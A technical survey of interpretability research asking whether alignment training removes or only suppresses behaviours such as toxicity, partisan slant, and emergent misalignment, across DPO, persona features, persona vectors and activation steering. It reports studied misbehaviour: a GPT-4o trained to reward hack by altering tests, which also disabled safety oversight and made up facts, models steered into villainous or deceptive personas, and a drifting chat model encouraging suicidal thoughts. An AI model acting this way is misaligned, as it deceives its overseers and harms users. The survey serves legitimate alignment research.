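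| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Becomes less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The 2024 explanation covered only neurons in the first row. When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups, toxicity in GPT-2 fell to 0.139, compared with 0.210 with DPO by their measure. The patch also beat DPO in Mistral and came close to it in Llama and Gemma. It could do better than DPO because it left out the neurons that DPO had made more toxic. However, the patched models did slightly worse on a test of how closely their text matched real Wikipedia continuations.

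A 1% adjustment to the activations of about 55% of the neurons imitated DPO without any training. Each activation went up or down depending on which way the neuron's value vector pointed. In Llama, this reduced toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score as after DPO.

Yang and colleagues' results support much of the earlier account. The value vectors before and after correction again had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the correction again consisted of small changes spread across the network. Yang and colleagues also agree that the harmful capability remains, and describe it as "thinly masked". They suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model could therefore bring it back, but they don't test this by disturbing the corrected models at random.

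The result of the seven-vector experiment also still holds, but it has to be interpreted differently. Strengthening a few toxic neurons restored all of GPT-2's toxicity, even though weakening such neurons accounts for at most 24% of how DPO reduced it. An edit can therefore bring a behavior back without undoing what the correction did, so its success is only weak evidence about how the correction worked.

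The four groups depend on measuring toxicity along one direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed toward toxicity along one and away from it along another. The finding that the correction is widespread is therefore more secure than the division into four groups.

### Political slant in Llama 3.1

The researchers in the toxicity studies applied one narrow correction themselves. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) instead examines a developer's whole post-training process by comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version Meta trained from it. Meta used fine-tuning on example answers, training on the best of several generated answers, and DPO, so the two versions differ in how they converse and follow instructions as well as in how they handle politics.

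The base and Instruct models' outputs differ clearly. When Tam gave the base model the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it continued in the voice of that conservative think tank. It also referred to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as "we" and wrote that access to abortion should be a right. The Instruct model described both organizations from the outside, and it called abortion a complex topic before listing arguments on each side.

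Tam compared the activations using a probe from a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). She had trained it on the Instruct model's layer 18 activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probe's AUC was 0.935, so a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. She also trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at once. She read the tweets that activated the most informative features and identified five features that track political content, such as attacks on President Biden.

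She then ran 84 prompts through both models, on subjects ranging from abortion to how to cook a steak.

| Measure across the 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest partisan score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Range of scores | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different SAE features active | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Active on a few prompts | Inactive on every prompt |

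Finally, Tam steered both models on 12 prompts by adding individual features at layer 18. When she added the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model described what the programs are designed to promote. She concludes that post-training left the model's partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output.

### Does the evidence show a disconnection?

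Tam cautions that the base model's scores can't be read as partisanship because she trained the probe only on the Instruct model. Republican tweets had an average score of 0.080 and a standard deviation of 0.097, so the base model's score of 1.253 for the Heritage Foundation prompt is about 12 standard deviations above that average. In the base model, the direction is probably responding to something besides politics, so the fall in the range from 1.753 to 0.399 can't show how much partisanship post-training hid or removed.

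Even in the Instruct model, the score is a poor guide to slant on these prompts. The model gives even-handed answers, yet its average score is 0.169, higher than that of Republican tweets. Tam traces about two thirds of that average to a constant that the autoencoder learned from the tweets. Most of the net contribution from features comes from one feature that responds to a formal style with numbered points and cited statistics.

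The prompt format could also explain some of the narrowing. The Instruct model often restates the subject before answering, which suggests that Tam gave it the prompts in chat format. If she also read the activation at the last token, that token would have been the same template marker for every prompt, while the base model's last token would have varied. Activations at identical tokens may well be more alike and share more features. Running the base model with the same template would show how much of the difference remains.

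Tam takes the five inactive policy features as a sign of disconnection. They could also indicate partial removal, because political prompts sometimes activated them before the correction but no longer do. However, Tam found these features by running the *Instruct* model on political tweets, so the corrected model still has them. They may be inactive on the 84 prompts because the model now treats such prompts as requests for an overview. It is also unclear whether they represent the same thing in the base model, where one of them responded to prompts about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

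One piece of Tam's argument is true by arithmetic. She reports that steering shifts the partisan score equally in both models, and takes this as evidence that their internal representations still respond in the same way. But the score is the activation's component along the probe direction $\hat{w}$, so adding a multiple $\alpha$ of any feature direction $\hat{d}$ always changes it by

$$(h + \alpha\hat{d})\cdot\hat{w} - h\cdot\hat{w} = \alpha\,\hat{d}\cdot\hat{w}.$$

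The original activation $h$ cancels out. The shift would be the same in a model that knew nothing about politics.

The difference in the steered text is real, but it doesn't show that partisan activations are completely disconnected from the output. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction on 150 prompts. For an opening about Medicare for All, steering left produced praise for a fairer health system, and steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Partisan activations can therefore still affect the output, although steering single features was not enough at the strengths she tried.

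Even the whole direction didn't reliably control the slant. When pushed to the right, the model still argued against repealing Obamacare. Ablating the direction made its description of Bernie Sanders neutral, but it still gave a conservative argument against Medicare for All. The model's political content evidently isn't confined to this direction, so we can infer little about the rest of that content from the direction's survival.

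It is also unclear which disposition the correction was meant to change. The base model wrote as a conservative for the Heritage Foundation and as a liberal for the ACLU, so its main tendency may have been to imitate whoever probably wrote the prompt. Post-training may have replaced that with a tendency to write like a careful assistant. The prominence of the formal-style feature fits this explanation. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) also fits it, finding that preference training in its setup relied more on style and formatting features than on features for concepts such as honesty.

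### The answer depends on the property

Finding the relevant direction separately in each version makes the comparison fairer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for truthfulness and refusal in several model families, including Llama 3.1 8B. The truthfulness directions of the base and post-trained models were very similar. Their refusal directions were less similar, which agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding in OLMo-3.

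To study factual knowledge, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model judged the false statement, they replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the true one and measured how far this moved the answer toward "TRUE". Repeating this at each layer and token gave a map of where the model holds the relevant information. In Llama, the maps for the base and Instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset.

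Du and colleagues also copied activations between the base and post-trained models. Base activations nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. Post-training thus kept the old representations usable and added new ones. A researcher could conclude that post-training changed the model very little or substantially, depending on whether they tested facts or refusal. A claim about partisanship therefore needs its own test, starting with a probe trained on the base model.

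### Signs of both gating and erasing

Some corrections may both block and weaken a model's knowledge. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked 26 models 864 questions from public opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. They focused mainly on 29 questions about subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence.

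When a model refused to answer, they looked at the probabilities it had given to the survey's answer options at the first token of its reply. From these they calculated the answer the model would have given on average, $\hat{y}$, and compared it with the average human answer, $y$:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}.$$

On a scale from 1 to 4, for example, a model average of 2.4 and a human average of 3.0 give a score of 0.8.

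On the sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld scored 0.718 and those they gave freely scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training blocks accurate answers that the model has already formed. But the difference of 0.028 is small, and it disappears on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. In a check on one model, reversing the order of the answer options changed individual scores by an average of 0.147, about five times that difference. The results are stronger evidence that models kept much of their knowledge than that the withheld answers were more accurate.

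Comparing several stages of training gives more evidence that the model kept its knowledge. OLMo-3-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after fine-tuning on example answers, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give scored an average of 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at those stages. These averages could have stayed high despite a loss of knowledge if the model had learned to refuse the questions it would have answered badly. To check for this, the researchers looked only at questions that the smaller OLMo-3-7B had answered at every stage, and the score still rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

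Their best evidence for a gate comes from Tulu-3-8B after DPO. They found questions that the model answered for one country but refused for another, and copied activations from the answered version into the refused one. This turned a refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 cases, while copying in the other direction turned an answer into a refusal in only 7. The 48 cases come from just eight questions, but each pair uses the same question, so its subject alone can't explain the difference.

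Zahraei and colleagues also found a possible component of the gate, an SAE feature that was active on 28.6% of the sensitive items and none of the harmless ones. They trained 30 autoencoders on the final version of Tulu-3-8B and ablated the most selective feature in each. Ablation raised the model's predicted answers to sensitive questions by 0.292 points on average, but it raised them in only 16 of the 30 cases. The test also measured which number the model would choose, not whether it would refuse.

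The effect was just as large in the DPO version, so the researchers attribute the feature to DPO. But they ran ablations on only these two versions, so the feature could have formed earlier, during fine-tuning. They found no reliable equivalent in OLMo or Llama.

The signs of erasing come from probes trained to predict how answers differ between countries. The probes explained 6–14% of the variation in early layers, but their $R^2$ was negative in the last few layers. The researchers suggest that safety training reverses the cultural information in those last layers. However, a negative $R^2$ means only that a probe did worse than guessing the average, which could also happen if the information were missing or in a form the probe couldn't read. The researchers probed only models that already had post-training, so a base model might show the same pattern.

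Zahraei and colleagues judge that training both blocks the answers and partly counteracts the underlying information, and that blocking has the larger effect on sensitive questions. The evidence for blocking is considerably stronger. But it concerns knowledge of opinions in various countries, which a model can keep whether or not it is inclined to express those opinions.

### What two versions of a model can settle

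Researchers can compare versions of a model from before and after a correction to find what changed. They can then test whether those changes account for the new behavior by patching, which means copying activations from one version into the other. The clearest example is Yang and colleagues' work on DPO, where copying the changed activations into the original models reproduced most or all of the correction. Versions saved at intermediate stages of training can also narrow down when a change occurred, if researchers test every stage.

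Finding the old weights or directions intact doesn't prove that the old disposition remains. GPT-2's toxicity score fell by more than half while its weight vectors hardly moved, so what a model tends to write can change a lot while its weights stay nearly the same. Models also use the same parts for several purposes, so a model that never insults anyone may still need the vectors that promote insulting words when it quotes an insult. If the corrected GPT-2 relearned toxicity no faster than a model learning it for the first time, the correction would count as removal even with every toxic vector in place.

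Large internal changes don't prove that the behavior was removed either. Llama's Instruct version activated a very different set of features from its base version, yet steering could still make it write partisan text. Many of the changes may have had nothing to do with politics. A useful control would be to train the base model a similar amount on a neutral subject, such as answering cooking questions in a chat format, and count how many of the same changes appear. Those shared changes would be side effects of learning to chat.

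The larger obstacle is obtaining a matched model that never had the behavior. For GPT-2, researchers would have to repeat the original training on text without toxic language. For Llama, this is hardly feasible because so much of the text that models learn from contains political argument. Experiments on emergent misalignment avoid this problem because researchers can compare the misaligned and corrected versions with the model from before the bad behavior appeared.

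## Persona features before and after re-alignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o: the original, one with emergent misalignment, and the misaligned one after *re-alignment*, which is further training on good examples. The researchers tracked an internal feature for a villainous character. Its activation fell as the model's behavior improved, but after one of their two corrections it stayed above its original level even though the model had almost stopped misbehaving.

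### Finding the "toxic persona" feature

Training on insecure code is only one of many ways to misalign GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues had the model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers from any one field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. To measure misalignment, they asked 44 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Their misalignment score is the share of answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts.

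Training on bad advice also misaligned a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no refusal training, about as much as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment is therefore not simply the result of refusal training being lost.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers went through four steps.

1. **Train a sparse autoencoder.** They trained it on activations from the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o, using ordinary pre-training text. It has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active at each token.
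2. **Rank the features.** They ran the original model and nine misaligned models on the 44 questions, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtracted: $\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{before}}$. A feature's number is its place in this ranking, so #10 had the tenth-largest average rise.
3. **Steer with the top 1,000.** They added each feature to the original model's activations at a fixed strength. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they then looked for the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
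4. **Interpret the best ten.** They read the texts that most strongly activate each of the ten features with the most control over misalignment.

Feature #10 had the strongest effect. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules), especially ones that tell the model to play a character with no rules. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the feature made it answer like a comic-book villain, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better. Wang and colleagues therefore call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

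Among the models trained on the synthetic advice and code, the rise in feature #10 was enough by itself to separate every misaligned model from every aligned one. But the feature doesn't account for all of the misbehavior. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which increased when steering with one of the sarcasm features.

To explain why training on bad advice about cars strengthens the toxic persona feature (#10), the researchers steered the original model towards #10 and measured how well it predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on all the sets of incorrect advice and got worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. Training can therefore easily make bad advice more likely by strengthening the toxic persona, which also brings out the persona's other traits.

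Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each model misaligned by training on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the field itself. Training on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity.

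In Gemma 2 9B, steering with features chosen for their meaning produced misaligned answers at an average rate of 4.63%, compared with 0.06% for a control set of 50 random features. Both sets came from the 200 features that had risen most, but how much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered the model. A feature that is still raised after a correction may therefore have little influence on the model's behavior.

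Vetter and colleagues suggest that bad training may link a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. If so, a correction only has to break that link, and the persona itself can remain. To test the correction, researchers would then measure how active the persona is when someone asks the model an ordinary question, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues did.

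### When the feature rose but the score stayed at zero

In two cases, feature #10 rose in models that scored 0% on misalignment. In the first, Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. In both fields, feature #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad.

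The second case was a model trained to *reward hack*, or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as changing or skipping the tests the code had to pass. Feature #10 was more active in this model than in one trained on honest answers, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

The reward-hacking model misbehaved in ways that the 44 questions didn't cover. On other tests, it more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have, disabled safety oversight that got in the way of its goal, and made up facts. Steering the original model towards feature #10 increased the last two behaviors, so the feature may have contributed to them.

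The 5% mixtures are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that it took a slightly smaller share of insecure code to make the model write vulnerable code than to make it misbehave more broadly. A small rise in #10 might therefore reflect either a narrow habit of writing bad code or a broader tendency too weak for the questions to detect.

A model can also give misaligned answers when feature #10 is not very active. GPT-4o sometimes did this after training on answers written by people, good or bad, but only once it had also become somewhat incoherent. The researchers think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, and a developer who monitored only feature #10 could miss it.

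### Re-aligning GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues re-aligned two copies of the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code, training one on secure code and the other on correct health advice. After 35 steps of secure code, which they count as 120 examples, the misalignment score was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps of health advice, it was 0.5%.

Recovery was slower on a broader set of 179 questions. Every kind of misbehavior decreased, but some took much longer than 35 steps, and some had not fully returned to baseline after 180 steps. The copy trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the same domain may reverse the bad training more effectively, while good data from another domain mainly stops the misalignment from spreading to other subjects.

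An appendix to the paper shows that feature #10's activation fell roughly in line with the misalignment score during re-alignment. In the copy trained on health advice, however, it did not return to baseline.

This fits their suggestion, but it doesn't show that the copy kept a hidden villainous disposition. The copy still wrote more insecure code, and #10 can be more active in models whose only visible fault is narrow, so the remaining activation might come from the coding habit.

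Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training both corrected copies and the original GPT-4o on insecure code, then counting how many examples each needs to become broadly misaligned. If the leftover activation marks a suppressed disposition, the copy corrected with health advice should need the fewest. If all three need about the same number, the correction removed the broad misalignment in both copies, regardless of #10's activation.

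### What fast re-alignment shows

Training on 120 examples of secure code can undo the effects of 6,000 examples of bad training. A model that had never learned to be a helpful assistant could hardly learn it from so few examples, so GPT-4o must have kept most of what it had learned about being one. The bad training therefore suppressed the good disposition without removing it. Re-alignment might do the same to the bad disposition, so its speed is better evidence that the good disposition survived than that the bad one was shallow and is now gone.

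Some of the speed may also come from superficial differences in the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to greatly reduce misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the correction removed the misalignment and made the model harder to misalign than it was originally.

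But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. Whether this was suppression depends on whether the second round took fewer examples than the first.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment in the weights. Their training changed only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model. Earlier work reported that such an adapter changes direction sharply around the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn early in training, but it did not coincide with a change in behavior. Later rounds showed many turns, whether the model was getting better or worse. A sudden change in the weights is therefore not a reliable sign that a disposition has appeared or disappeared.

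### How broadly re-alignment works

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether the good examples used to re-align a model have to match the bad ones that misaligned it. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing) to get 12 kinds of data, each with good and bad answers to the same prompts. They misaligned a model with each kind of bad data and then re-aligned each misaligned model with each kind of good data, giving 144 combinations for each of Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

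Most kinds of good data brought misalignment close to zero across 240 prompts covering 29 subjects, regardless of which bad data had caused it. Misalignment spread less evenly and was usually strongest on prompts with the same task as the bad data, so a model trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more when tutoring than when summarizing.

Each correction in the grids used 4,100 good examples, many more than Wang and colleagues needed. The grids therefore show how broadly re-alignment works, but not how quickly.

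In a second set of experiments, Askin and colleagues trained a misaligned "student" model to match an aligned "teacher". In one version, the student copied the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. An aligned teacher could re-align the student even when both processed the same kind of harmful text that had misaligned the student. Aligned teachers brought students almost back to their original behavior, but misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment to aligned students.

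The researchers think this asymmetry may come from the extensive safety training that all these models had before the experiments. If so, it would be another case of savings, because the student models were relearning good behavior, while the bad behavior was new to them.

A model can still misbehave when its overall misalignment rate is near zero. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately in 8 open models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A correction might likewise remove the behaviors that make up most of the overall rate and leave others. For example, GPT-4o still wrote insecure code after training on health advice.

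Another behavioral check is to ask a model how harmful it is. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after the bad training than they did before it or after re-alignment. This is further evidence that re-alignment has broad effects. But a self-rating is also an output, so a correction could change it without changing the model's disposition.

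All of these results require a clearly misaligned model to correct. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Re-alignment might work differently on a disposition that formed over a much longer period of training.

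### The assistant persona

Bad training also weakens features that support good behavior. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* extended the GPT-4o analysis to the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. The feature that fell most, #-1, is active on text that explains things or gives practical instructions. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. The post calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

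Steering misaligned models towards this feature brought their misalignment scores below 1%, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent. Steering with the other helpful features made the models less coherent. Steering the original model away from many of the features that worked best for re-alignment did little to misalign it. In contrast, steering towards the toxic persona feature misaligned the original model, and steering away from it re-aligned the misaligned ones. OpenAI therefore describes the bad persona features as drivers of misalignment and the helpful ones as protection against it.

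Vetter and colleagues got similar results in open models by strengthening features that bad training had weakened. The table shows one example for each of three models trained on bad medical advice.

| Model | Strengthened feature | Misalignment before | Misalignment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements about being an assistant | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
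| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

The method was less reliable for models trained on bad security advice, and it did not make any of the models more coherent.

These results suggest that a correction could make a model behave well by strengthening the assistant persona while leaving the bad one as it is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model misbehaves whenever $b - g$ is above zero, where $b$ is the strength of the bad persona and $g$ is the strength of the assistant persona. A correction that raises $g$ above $b$ would stop the misbehavior without reducing $b$.

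| Version of the model | $b$ | $g$ | $b - g$ | $b - g$ if a prompt lowers $g$ by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Misaligned | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Corrected by strengthening $g$ only | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Corrected by restoring both | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

Both corrected models behave well on ordinary prompts. When a prompt weakens the assistant persona, only the model that still has a strong bad persona misbehaves. This could help explain why certain cues in a prompt can bring back misalignment in some re-aligned models. The example also fits OpenAI's finding that weakening the helpful features has little effect on the original model, whose bad persona is already weak.

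Real features needn't combine by subtraction, and strengthening one persona may weaken the other. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show how re-alignment training balances the two, because it restored the assistant persona by steering and left the weights unchanged. The training that Wang and colleagues used did weaken the toxic persona, so it didn't work only by strengthening the good one. But the copy corrected with health advice may reflect some of both changes. Finding out would require measuring #10 and #-1 in the same corrected models, on ordinary questions and on prompts that pull the model away from its usual role.

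### Persona vectors

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and someone has to work out what their features mean. *Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, start from a trait that the researcher has already named, such as malice. The researcher describes the trait, and a language model writes instructions that bring it out, instructions that bring out its opposite, and questions that should get different answers under the two sets of instructions. The model under study answers the questions under both sets, and a judge model checks which answers show the trait. The persona vector $v$ is the mean activation for answers with the trait minus the mean activation for answers without it, much like a refusal direction.

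Researchers can use the vector, or its length-1 version $\hat{v}$, in three ways.

- **Predicting a trait.** Before the model writes anything, they read the component $\hat{v}\cdot h$ at the last token of the prompt. A high value suggests that the coming reply will show the trait.
- **Steering.** They steer along $v$ in either direction to strengthen or weaken the trait.
- **Tracking training.** They run two versions of a model on the same prompts and compute $\hat{v}\cdot(\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}})$. A positive value means that training moved the model towards the trait.

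With three versions of a model, one can also calculate how much of the shift a correction reversed. If $s$ is the average component along the vector, the share is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{misaligned}} - s_{\text{corrected}}}{s_{\text{misaligned}} - s_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose bad training raises the average from 0.2 to 1.2 and re-alignment lowers it to 0.4. Then $R$ is 0.8, so a fifth of the shift remains. The same formula works for a feature such as #10. $R$ doesn't measure removal, though, because a model could have an $R$ of 1 and still relearn the behavior unusually fast.

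Persona vectors and autoencoders can miss changes they weren't built to find. A persona vector measures only the trait someone chose to describe. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder contains only features it learned from the base model, and Vetter and colleagues point out that comparing models this way shows which existing features rose or fell but not which new ones formed. Every known feature could be back at baseline while a new one produces part of the old behavior. Wang and colleagues expect this to be a smaller problem after brief fine-tuning than after long training, which may require tools that learn features from both versions of a model.

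### The Assistant Axis

The assistant is itself a character that developers train a model to play, so it matters how firmly ordinary models stay in that role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a method much like persona vectors to map the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, kept those that expressed the role, and averaged the activations. They did the same for the model's default behavior.

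They then looked for the directions along which the roles differ most. In all three models, the main direction runs from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as consultant and reviewer. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was only 0.03 from one end of this direction, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other leading directions. The researchers define the *Assistant Axis* as the model's average default activation minus its average activation over all the roles it fully played.

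Part of this structure seems to come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on the same replies, its main directions were nearly identical to those of the post-trained model. Some of this similarity may come from the text, since the post-trained model had generated the replies. Steering gives separate evidence, because pushing base models along the axis mainly favored helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. Post-training thus appears to have built the assistant partly from characters already represented in the base model.

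Steering the models slightly away from the assistant role made them more likely to take on another identity completely, and stronger steering often led to a mystical or theatrical style. In ordinary conversation, emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature also moved them away from the role, while requests for coding help or practical instructions kept them close to it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted from the role until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

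Lu and colleagues prevented much of this with *activation capping*, which moves activations back into their normal range along the axis when they leave it. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. They conclude that post-training moves a model to a particular region among its possible characters but ties it there only loosely.

This finding comes from ordinary chat models that nobody had deliberately misaligned. A re-aligned model that turns hostile during a long emotional conversation may therefore be showing the same weakness as any other chat model, rather than a return of its old persona. To tell the difference, researchers would need to run the same conversation with the original model and check whether the re-aligned one drifts further or sooner, and whether it drifts towards the character that the bad training had strengthened.

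## Does steering reveal an old disposition or create a new one?

If steering makes a re-aligned model misbehave again, the old disposition may have survived the correction, or the steering may have produced the misbehavior by itself. Experiments on ordinary models show that steering alone can cause misbehavior.

### Steering a model that never misbehaved

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, before giving it any bad training. The model first answered a question under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

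He did this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code). In each field, he kept the four directions that best captured the differences. These directions and all their combinations form a *subspace*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces from different fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random subspaces of the same size would overlap by about 0.0008. The ordinary model therefore already had a representation of a reckless writer that was much the same from field to field.

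For steering, Nadaf built a separate version of the subspace at each of three layers (18, 24 and 30 of 48) and added its main direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, \hat{u}.$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $s$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the *dose*, so a dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. A judge model rated 700 answers at each dose, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

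| Dose | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Coherent answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

The rate falls at the highest dose because few answers still make sense. Of those that do, 87% are misaligned.

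When steered at a dose of 0.30, the ordinary model gave misaligned answers 45.4% of the time, compared with 27.7% for a copy that Nadaf had trained on bad financial advice. Without steering, the ordinary model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at a standard set of questions. If a re-aligned model had produced the same 45.4% under steering, it would have looked like strong evidence of a suppressed disposition.

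The random-direction control doesn't rule out this mistake. It shows that the effect depends on the persona direction, not on disturbing the model in general, but it can't show whether the model already had any tendency to act like that persona.

Other work also suggests that harmful behavior is easy to create by steering. Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o misbehave by strengthening its toxic persona feature. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviors to amplify, but steering often failed to enforce formatting rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel.

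The source of the direction matters too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy and injects the difference into the base model, so the direction contains information about the bad training. Nadaf's direction came from the ordinary model alone, which means that model already contained everything the steering needed.

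### Comparing doses

Since enough steering can make an ordinary model misbehave, the useful question is whether a corrected model needs less of it. One can compare the doses at which the two models reach the same rate of misaligned answers:

$$D = \frac{\text{dose needed in a model that was never misaligned}}{\text{dose needed in the corrected model}}.$$

In Nadaf's experiment, the ordinary model needed a dose of 0.25 to give misaligned answers about 20% of the time. If a re-aligned copy also needed 0.25, $D$ would be 1, and steering would provide no evidence that the old disposition remained. If the copy needed only 0.10, $D$ would be 2.5, which steering alone could hardly explain, because the ordinary model gave no misaligned answers at that dose.

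A corrected model could need less steering to misbehave because its activations already lie partway toward the persona. For example, if misbehavior reaches the chosen rate at 0.25 along the direction and the corrected model starts at 0.05, it needs a push of only 0.20. Checking for this is one way to find out whether leftover activation matters, such as the toxic persona activity that remained in GPT-4o after it was re-aligned with health advice. Alternatively, its activations could be back to normal while later layers still respond more strongly to the persona direction.

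A fair comparison requires using the same direction, layers, questions and judge for both models, and their answers should be about equally coherent. Testing a third model, a copy of the original given the same amount of training on harmless examples, would also help. If that copy also became easier to steer, the lower dose would be a side effect of further training.

Even a high $D$ would only be evidence of a lasting difference from the original model. Establishing suppression would still take a retraining test.

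### Ablating the subspace during and after training

Nadaf also tested whether emergent misalignment depends on the persona subspace. He trained the ordinary model on bad financial advice while ablating the subspace at the three layers, then stopped the ablation before testing. None of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary training and 27.5% when he ablated a random subspace instead. Each figure comes from 2,100 answers across three training runs.

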